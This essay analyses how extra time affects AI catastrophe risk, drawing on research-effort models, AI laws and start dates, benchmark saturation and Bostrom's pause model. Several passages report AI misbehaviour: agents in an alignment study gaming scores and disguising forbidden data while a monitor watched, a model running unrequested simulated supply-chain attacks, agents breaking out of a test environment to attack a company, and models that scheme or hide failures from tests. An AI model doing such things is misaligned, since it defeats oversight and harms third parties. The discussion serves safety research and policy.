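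How much an extra year adds to total effort depends on how the field has grown. If the number of researchers has been constant for four years, a fifth year adds 25% to the total, and if it has been constant for ten years, an eleventh adds 10%. If the number grows by 21% every year for a long time, the total also grows by about 21% a year, which is worth 2.8 points. According to a report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), diminishing returns make a unit of work more valuable if the solution turns out to be needed early, because less work will have been done by then. For the same reason, in a field of constant size, losing a year does more harm when advanced AI is near than when it is far away.

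If alignment is still unsolved after a lot of work, we can rule out the lower estimates of its difficulty, which leaves a narrower range. The same proportional increase in effort is then more likely to solve it.

| Rise in total effort | Chance of success if difficulty could be up to 1,000 times the effort so far | Up to 100 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
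| 25% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 15.1% | 30.1% |

Failing to solve alignment would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because developers might decide not to launch, keep a misaligned system under control, or be lucky. If half of the failures would end in catastrophe, an extra year that raises the chance of success by 3.2 percentage points lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.6 points, and one that raises it by 1.4 points lowers the risk by 0.7 points. The guess in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, one point a year, falls between these two reductions. For someone who estimates AI risk at 20%, they are relative reductions of 8% and 3.5% a year, both between the two rates assumed earlier.

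In this model, at 25% growth a year, four weeks of work add about 1.7% to total effort. A product release that brought advanced AI forward by four weeks could therefore make up for the lost time if it drew enough people into safety research to raise total effort by roughly that much. This would not work for serial research, because extra people cannot replace the lost weeks.

Measuring effort by Coefficient Giving's funding since 2024 would give a much larger answer, but it would greatly overstate what a year adds because it leaves out all earlier spending and counts committed money as completed research. The commitments for 2026 would nearly triple the total since 2024, which adds over 15 points in the model.

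Cotton-Barratt intends the model for cases where people have very little idea how hard a problem is, and he describes situations in which it fails. If a problem includes a large, predictable task, such as years of routine testing, researchers can't succeed until they have done it. If there is a slow but reliable method, success becomes very likely once researchers have done enough work to complete it. Early progress can also be misleading, because nearly all the difficulty may lie in one unsolved part.

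The single threshold D also looks unrealistic, because alignment may be a collection of problems, and solving each one would remove some of the danger. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the idea of logarithmic returns to whole research fields. If that is right, the benefit of an extra year still depends on the proportional increase in effort, but risk falls gradually rather than all at once. The width of the range of possible difficulties remains a guess. If the difficulty could vary by a factor of a million, an extra year would help half as much.

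### When AI does most of the work

The calculations so far count only human research, but many current plans rely on AI systems to do most of the research shortly before more powerful systems arrive. *What's the short timeline plan?* describes a developer that uses its first human-level AI to do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year. The paper assumes that existing tools improve in the two or three years before that AI is built, but that there are no major alignment breakthroughs.

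If such a plan works, an extra year of human research adds very little to the total. Suppose humans have done 100 units of work and an extra year would add 25. Without AI researchers, the extra year raises the chance of success by 3.2 percentage points. If AI researchers later add 900 units, the extra year raises the total from 1,000 to 1,025 and the chance of success by only 0.36 points. If they add 9,900 units, the gain is 0.04 points. Extra time would then matter mostly while the AI researchers are working.

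This calculation assumes that the AI's research is sound. *What's the short timeline plan?* gives two minimum conditions. The developer must keep the model from being stolen or escaping, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be scheming (secretly working against its developers) in a way they can't detect or stop. Human research done beforehand can make both conditions more likely to hold. In the example, 900 units of sound AI research raise the chance of success by 33 points. If an extra year of human work made the AI's research 3 points more likely to be sound, this alone would add about 1 point to the chance of success, nearly three times the year's direct contribution.

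Automated alignment research can fail even if the AI isn't scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment involves many tasks for which humans cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor the humans notice. Developers would then mistakenly believe the next system was safe and launch it, so more research output could increase the risk. In that case, extra time would help only if people used it to check the work.

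### What automated researchers have achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI agents could do one part of alignment research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each team tried to train one bad behaviour out of a small open-weight model. The behaviour came from a list of ten that included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score. Agents could see what the others had tried, and each team worked for up to 48 hours.

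Chen and colleagues took several precautions against false success. Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks and fell to zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them. They kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvement remained when they ran selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. Separate audits, in which an AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, showed improvement in almost every case.

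Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long costs roughly $130 at about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips for training, while a researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

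The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each result and try again, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero, which made the standard easy to beat. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for humans to refine. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

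They also ran a test closer to what developers will face, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

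Calendar time seems to matter little for problems like these. Agents can test hundreds of ideas in a few days, mainly because each test is quick and has a clear score. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and observing them reliably may take many long runs. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Researchers also have no benchmark for failures that nobody has noticed.

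Cheating was uncommon. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable and more determined agent might escape detection more often.

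### If alignment is very easy or very hard

The experiments somewhat support the view that alignment mostly means finding bad behaviour and training it away. Someone who is 95% sure that existing methods will be good enough can expect little from a delay. Even if the other 5% is spread over a thousandfold range of difficulty, a year that raises total effort by 25% adds only about 0.16 points to the chance of success. The benchmarks cannot justify that much confidence, because they measure known behaviours in models far less capable than superintelligence. An optimist has to believe that the same methods will keep working when models can recognise and evade the tests.

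A very pessimistic view can also make a single year nearly worthless. If the slowest part of the research needs at least another 30 years and advanced AI is five years away, only a delay of 25 years or more would change the outcome. Soares comes close to this position, since he calls even his example of pieces of research that take 25 years optimistic. He still opposes speeding up AI, because he expects that if humanity succeeds, advanced AI will probably have taken longer to arrive than he now predicts. In that case, losing a year could change the outcome.

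A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* gives a figure between these extremes. The commenter guesses that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and reaching strong superintelligence is worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If that period would otherwise last four years, a fifth year is about a third of a doubling, worth roughly 0.16% to 0.32%. In the model with a thousandfold range, doubling total research effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment. The two figures measure different things, but anyone who accepts the commenter's guess must think either that extra time rarely decides whether alignment succeeds or that failure usually destroys much less than the whole value of the future.

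## Do governments and evaluators become readier with time?

Governments might use an extra year to pass laws and hire staff, and evaluators, who test how capable and dangerous AI models are, might use it to build better tests. How much of this preparation the world loses when AI speeds up depends on what sets the pace of the preparation.

Some preparation happens on a schedule that doesn't change when AI progress speeds up. If a law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and an investment boom brings advanced AI forward by six months, developers spend six months less under the law before advanced AI arrives. Hiring and technical standards work in much the same way.

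Other preparation has to wait until AI systems are more capable. For example, nobody can properly test how an AI system handles a month-long project until some system can attempt one. If all AI progress happens six months earlier, evaluators can start that test that much sooner.

An event such as an accident that alarms the public can also prompt governments and evaluators to prepare. Models must be capable enough to cause such an accident, so faster progress tends to bring one sooner.

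Acceleration therefore reduces readiness most when preparation depends on calendar time. It can still reduce readiness when a new capability or an accident prompts the preparation, because the work takes months once it begins. Suppose an accident happens two years before advanced AI arrives, and a government needs 18 months to respond. The government finishes six months early. If AI progress had jumped forward by a year before the accident, both the accident and advanced AI would have come a year sooner, and the government would still have finished six months early. If the jump had come after the accident, advanced AI would have arrived six months before the government was ready.

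### Laws with start dates

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use in recruitment or credit scoring. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

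Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and countries had been slow to set up national authorities. According to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), the data privacy consultant Andres Ojaver told a conference in Baku in October that member states were still setting up these authorities. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

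The postponement affects the risk of catastrophe less than its length suggests. The postponed high-risk duties mostly concern decisions about jobs, loans, schooling and policing, and the safety of ordinary products. Advanced AI is more likely to develop from general-purpose models, which are covered by separate duties that have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, as scheduled. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office also gained powers to inspect premises and demand access to AI systems.

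New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor did not announce the first full-time hire for the office that will run it, a deputy director, until 21 September 2026, about three months before that date, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

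The date had not changed as of late autumn. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a registration portal was already open and that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire independent auditors every year. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, but the audits do not start until 2028 (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). Developers also do not have to publish a safety framework until then.

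| Rule | Start date | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Started on schedule |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by the Digital Omnibus |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Amended in March 2026, date still standing in November |
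| Illinois's independent audits | 1 January 2028 | No postponement reported |

States can also drop AI laws before they take effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices to consumers, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws in general, but by the end of November Congress had passed no statute to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

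The state laws also use "catastrophic risk" for much smaller disasters than the ones at issue here. Illinois defines it as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, and New York sets the figure at 100 people, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A law could prevent several disasters of that size and do little to prevent extinction. The two kinds of risk have some overlap, however, because the Illinois definition includes models that evade their developer's control.

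### What does a missed start date cost?

We can estimate how much risk an acceleration adds by letting advanced AI arrive before a rule starts:

added risk = chance of arrival per month around the start date × months of acceleration × risk reduction from the rule

Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance per year of arriving around the time the rule starts. Bringing its arrival forward by one month adds 10/12, or 0.83 percentage points, to the chance that it comes before the rule. If the rule would have cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 points, the extra month adds 0.0083 × 5, or about 0.04 points, to that risk, which is roughly one chance in 2,400.

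Over a whole year, the same rule accounts for 0.5 points. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, safety research that removed a tenth of the risk each year was worth 2 points, as much as four such rules. And 5 points is a lot to expect from one law, since it would have to remove a quarter of the risk if the total is 20%.

| Chance of arrival per year | Rule cuts risk by 0.5 points | By 2 points | By 5 points |
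|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| 25% | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.104 |

The table shows how many percentage points of risk one month of acceleration adds. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very unlikely before 2028 should estimate that missing New York's start date adds almost no risk, and that missing the start of the Illinois audits adds rather more.

In practice, rules take time to reach full effect. Auditors have to learn the work, and New York's new office has to find out which reports are useful. Suppose a rule's benefit grows evenly from nothing to 5 points over two years. If advanced AI arrives during those two years, arriving a month earlier reduces the benefit by 5/24, or about 0.21 points. At 10% a year, the chance that it arrives in that period is 20%, so the expected loss is again about 0.04 points. A slow start spreads the loss over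 more possible arrival dates but does not change the total, as long as the chance of arrival stays the same throughout.

Postponing a rule adds as much risk as speeding up AI by the same amount of time. If the chance that advanced AI has arrived rises by 10 percentage points a year, a 16-month postponement adds 13.3 points to the chance that it arrives before the rule. If the rule would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 points, the postponement adds 0.67 points of risk, 16 times as much as a one-month acceleration. Lawmakers who set start dates may therefore affect this part of the risk much more than a company that releases a striking product.

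The formula assumes that a system launched before the start date escapes the rule completely, which is only sometimes true. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a system already on the market at the start date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. New York's law covers models operating in the state, so a developer that launched in December 2026 would still have duties in January 2027. Escaping the rule for a few weeks would matter mainly if most of the danger comes at launch rather than building up over years of use.

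### Tests that stop measuring

For evaluators, the problem is that capable models can make their tests useless. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, expresses a model's capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and running the model on the same tasks.

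In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model solved three of those five, and we treat them as a random sample of long tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from 15% to 95%. METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. The suite could not measure how far above 16 hours the model's horizon was.

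If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a successor at about 45 hours. An evaluator who needs six months to build a new test suite must therefore design it for systems nearly three times as capable, by this measure, as those available at the start. The four-month figure is uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, and METR's table from January 2026 implied about three months.

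Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate. If a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 128 hours, more than three working weeks, after one year and about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, after two. Evaluators can hire many people to attempt different tasks at once, but they can't time a person on a six-month task in less than six months. Advances in evaluation therefore follow advances in capability at first, but later they also need calendar time, so speeding up AI then does more harm than it first seems to.

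Hard benchmarks have not lasted long either. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had published the corrected version only in June, after finding errors in many FrontierMath problems, so that version was useful for about three months.

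Another limit is that a model's benchmark score can depend on the software it runs with. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions, the best leading model scored 0.5% in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for Astra from the same day: 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing context. A government setting a legal threshold by benchmark score would have to decide which score counts.

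Scores on mathematics and puzzles are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The AI Security Institute can measure danger more directly by observing what a model does in a simulated computer network. It tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model carried out an unrequested simulated attack on software suppliers, outside its assigned targets. The rate for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3%. These tests can reveal a dangerous tendency and show that it has become more common, but they can't establish that a model is safe, because it may behave differently outside a simulation or do harm in a way that no one thought to test.

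Evaluators also need early access to the model, which extra time alone does not provide. In November 2026, New York announced a state testing centre with more than 80 scientists and the use of a $500 million computing partnership. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026). Another year would give those scientists more experience, but they still could not examine an unreleased model unless a company or a new law gave them access.

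Laws can go out of date, as tests can. All three state laws define the models they cover by a fixed amount of training computation, 10^26 operations, but better methods may eventually produce dangerous models with less. New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature's vote. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 23-fold in that period. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favours starting with compulsory transparency because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with changes in AI. A duty to disclose safety tests can stay useful after the tests have changed, though it does not require anyone to run better ones.

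### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). Other developers' agents also broke into companies during tests.

On 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, and the executive order Trump signed the same day puts no obligations on private companies, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation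 of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

The commitments had dates by 3 December, when officials met the companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to announce a process to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. If the companies keep to these dates, the auditors will be in place five and a half months after the attack. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would grow by a factor of about 2.6 in that period.

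This is quick for a government, but the response mostly addresses the kind of accident that prompted it. Controls that stop agents from breaking into other companies would help against a misaligned system that tried to escape. They would do little about convincing errors in automated alignment research, since those errors might never cause a visible incident.

Congress has been slower. Several bills deal with AI agents that hack, and two of them would let victims sue the developers or operators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists these among many proposals that had not become law by mid-November. It also cites an exit poll from that month's congressional elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure combines worries about dangerous AI, local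 building projects and electricity prices, so it doesn't measure alarm about catastrophe.

The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Even when an event starts the policy process, how fast it moves depends in large part on elections and legislative sessions.

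### Would governments waste the extra time?

One objection is that governments gain little from extra time because they put things off until something goes wrong. The EU's postponement seems to support this. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that the EU had only given itself more time. New York also had well over a year between the legislature's vote and the law's start date, but it hired the first full-time member of its oversight office only near the end of that period.

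Acceleration still adds risk when a rule is postponed. If the chance that advanced AI arrives is 10% a year in both 2026 and 2027, postponing a rule from 2026 to 2027 changes when a month's acceleration matters, but the month still adds 0.04 points of risk. The added risk would disappear only if the rule were cancelled or useless, or if governments would finish it at a certain stage of AI progress however soon that stage came. If half of all planned rules are cancelled or turn out to be useless, the expected added risk halves to 0.02 points.

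Some governments also acted without waiting for an accident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and Illinois's governor signed the audit law five days before the attack began. Both laws are binding, whereas the federal response to the incidents has so far consisted mainly of voluntary promises, though some developers also paused parts of their own training for a few weeks. This is a small sample, and the accidents may lead to stronger laws in 2027. But in the United States, the laws with the most demanding safety duties came from ordinary legislative work that began before the accidents.

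The reply is more convincing about time that passes long before anyone takes the danger seriously. An extra month in 2015 would probably have produced no AI law. Now that the accidents have happened and several governments have set dates, acceleration would leave them less time to finish specific work. The EU's reasons for postponing its rules also support the value of that time. Its lawmakers cited missing standards and missing authorities, which people can put in place in 16 months if they work on them.

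Governments can also use extra time to pass laws that let them respond faster later. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in June 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". If this power were already law, the government could respond to an accident within days, provided that officials recognised the danger. Otherwise, Congress would have to pass a law after the accident, while AI continued to advance.

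Early versions of the bill could also limit what states can do. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would override state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, it will double nine times in three years, a roughly 500-fold increase. In November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed a different version that would leave stricter state laws in place.

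## Is a month just before advanced AI worth more than a month today?

Evaluators and alignment researchers can't test or study a system before it is built, so a month of safety work may reduce risk more once advanced AI exists than it does today. If so, a developer or government that can delay AI only once should do so late in development.

"Just before advanced AI" could mean the last month before anyone builds such a system, or a month in which a developer has built it but hasn't yet deployed it widely. Bostrom separates these periods in the longer version of his model, and a month is worth far more in the second period.

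### Safety progress at changing speeds

Bostrom calls the time until full AGI could technically be deployed Phase 1, and any deliberate pause after that Phase 2. During Phase 1, researchers can develop theory and study weaker systems, but they don't know exactly which algorithms AGI will use, so he expects moderate progress. When Phase 2 begins, they can run the real system in a closed environment, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work.

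He expects this to produce very fast progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. Progress would then drop back to roughly its Phase 1 speed for several years as researchers run out of tractable problems. After that it would become very slow, because only fundamental research or a new kind of AI architecture could reduce the risk further.

The formula extends the earlier exponential curve:

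P = p0 · e^(−R), where R = r1·t1 + r2·t2 + r3·t3 + …

As before, p0 is the risk of a launch today. Each t is the number of years spent in one period, and each r is that period's rate of safety progress.

Bostrom works through eight scenarios. In one, AGI is five years away, and if launching it today would carry a 20% risk, that risk falls as follows.

| Period | Length | Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk at the end |
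|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 5% | 15.5% |
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 10.8% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 8.1% |
| Medium progress | 5 years | 5% | 6.3% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | 6.1% after one year |

The 70% is a yearly rate, so 3.6 months of very fast progress remove only about 30% of the remaining risk. That is still 4.7 percentage points, slightly more than the previous five years remove.

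### What one more month adds

The value of a late month depends on how long the developer would have paused anyway. We can use the same rates to compare a month added to the pause with a month added to Phase 1.

| Pause already planned | Risk at launch | Points removed by one more month of pause | Points removed by one more month before AGI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 1.48 | 0.07 |
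| 3.6 months | 10.8% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 years | 8.1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 6.3 years | 6.3% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The first month of a pause removes about 22 times as much risk as an extra month of Phase 1. After 1.3 years the two are equal, and after 6.3 years the extra month of Phase 1 is worth more.

In this model, an extra Phase 1 month removes 0.43% of the remaining risk whether it comes now or right before someone builds AGI. The gain from an extra month is large only once researchers have the finished system to work on.

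The effect of a product release on risk therefore depends mainly on whether it shortens the pause. Suppose the leading developer plans to pause for three months. If the release brings AGI forward by a month and the pause stays the same length, the risk rises by about 0.05 points. If the release instead helps a rival catch up and the leader cuts its pause to two months, the risk rises by about 1.2 points.

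### How solid are the rates?

Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate his argument, and nobody has measured them. All eight scenarios use the same rates of 70%, 25% and 2%, and differ only in the length of Phase 1 and in whether moderate progress means 5% or 10% a year. If very fast progress meant 20% a year instead of 70%, the first month of a pause would remove 0.29 points, which is about 4 times as much as an early month removes, rather than 22 times.

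Chen and colleagues' agents got results quickly, which is some evidence that having the system helps. But those agents worked on known failures in small models, and a system that can recognise a test may hide its failures for longer than 3.6 months. If alignment depends on theory that takes decades to develop, as Soares believes, access to the finished system may not speed up the work much.

The sharp boundary between the phases is also a simplification. If AI improves gradually, researchers will have systems very similar to AGI before AGI. Some of the burst would then come early, spread over several generations of models, so the last months of Phase 1 would be worth more than the first.

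### How long should a pause last?

Bostrom calculates the best pause length for each scenario. The three scenarios below differ in how far away AGI is and how quickly risk falls in the meantime.

| Risk of a launch today | AGI in 5 years, 5% a year | AGI in 10 years, 5% a year | AGI in 20 years, 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | No pause |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | No pause |
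| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |

Many of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which the assumed rate of progress drops. If the assumed burst of progress lasted six months, many of the pauses would probably last six months too. The table is much stronger evidence for a short pause in general than for any particular length.

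The pause lengths also depend on Bostrom's choice to count only people who already exist, many of whom would die while waiting. Someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival could use the same risk curve with Binder's rule for when to stop waiting. In the scenario with a 20% risk and AGI five years away, they would pause for about 20 years if the background extinction rate were 0.1% a year, or 1.3 years if it were 1% a year, compared with Bostrom's 9.4 months.

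Near-AGI systems could also raise the background danger during a pause. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during Phase 2, the 9.4-month pause shrinks to 3.6 months. If only extinction risk counts, the background danger would have to approach 2% a month to outweigh the benefit of the first month of a pause. But after 1.3 years, a background danger of about 0.45% a year is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting longer.

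### Hurrying now in order to pause later

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1, and summarises the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, if the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to skip the five-year wait, build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years; if it is 80% or more, the best launch date is later than the default arrival of AGI.

The fast plan has a risk of catastrophe of about 10.5% at launch, compared with about 9.4% for waiting five years for AGI and then pausing for 9.4 months. The fast plan still scores higher in Bostrom's calculation because its launch comes about four and a half years sooner, which saves lives if it goes well. The slower plan is better for anyone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe, unless the background danger is high.

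Speeding up Phase 1 can lower the risk if it makes the pause longer. Suppose the launch date is fixed at five years from now. If AGI also takes five years, there is no pause and the risk is 15.5%. If developers build AGI in 3.7 years and study it for the remaining 1.3, the risk is about 8.6%.

At these rates, 16 extra days of pause during the burst make up for losing a year of Phase 1. Making up for the same loss takes about two months of pause during the next year, when progress is slower but still fast, and a full year during the medium period.

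A company could use this argument to justify racing ahead, but the plan works only if the company later pauses. Nothing in the model makes a developer keep its promise to pause once it has sped up and rivals are close behind. Bostrom considers the date of AGI harder to influence than the length of the pause, since the date depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

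### Using the pause to learn whether to launch

Besides making the system safer, a pause can give developers evidence about how dangerous it is. Another version of the model adds this effect. In this version, nobody knows the risk when AGI first exists. It is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and developers run a test each time safety work removes another fifth of the remaining risk.

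A system's chance of failing a test equals its actual risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. One pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a strong warning. The first test comes about two months into the pause at the very fast rate, while tests are more than four years apart at 5% a year.

If AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. If AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom counts both outcomes as improvements because he also values an earlier launch. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

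### Plans A to E

A developer can usually pause only while it stays ahead. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what people could do with leads of different lengths. Its risk estimates are for AI takeover, not extinction.

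| Plan | Who acts, and how | Time for safety work | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely and slow AI development down | 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Between A and E |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Between A and E |
| D | A small team inside a company works with limited computing power | No set period | Between A and E |
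| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | No set period | 75% |

Under Plan C, the company aims to quickly hand its work over to AI systems that it has made safe enough to trust. It can't use up its whole lead before this handover, because those systems will also need time to work safely before a rival overtakes them.

Dividing the difference in risk between Plan A and Plan E by the difference in time overstates the effect of time alone, because political will also differs between the plans. Plan A has 68 percentage points less risk and about 120 months more for safety, which comes to 0.57 points a month, or 6.8 points a year. But under Plan A, governments also cooperate and pay for a great deal of safety work. A company that made almost no effort under Plan E would not reach a 7% risk just because it had ten more years.

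Bostrom's rates give a rough estimate of how much a pause could reduce the risk. If the risk is 75% when AGI first exists, a ten-year pause would lower it to about 28%. The other 21 percentage points would have to come from something else, such as better cooperation or more careful developers. The pause would probably reduce the risk by less than this estimate, since Bostrom assumes that competent researchers use the time well.

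The average also doesn't show how much the months differ. At Bostrom's rates, the first 1.3 years account for about three quarters of the reduction in risk over ten years, and the last five years add very little. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, where a few months and the attitude of the company's leaders matter most.

### A ten-year delay in detail

The most detailed scenario of a long delay is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who works there, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

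In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, development continues until the mid-2030s and pauses when AI outperforms the best human experts. The delay is therefore not a ten-year halt starting from today's models. Until the pause, countries limit growth to one doubling a year through a trading scheme for computing power. Researchers have several years with very capable systems before anyone builds superintelligence, so the plan also relies heavily on late months.

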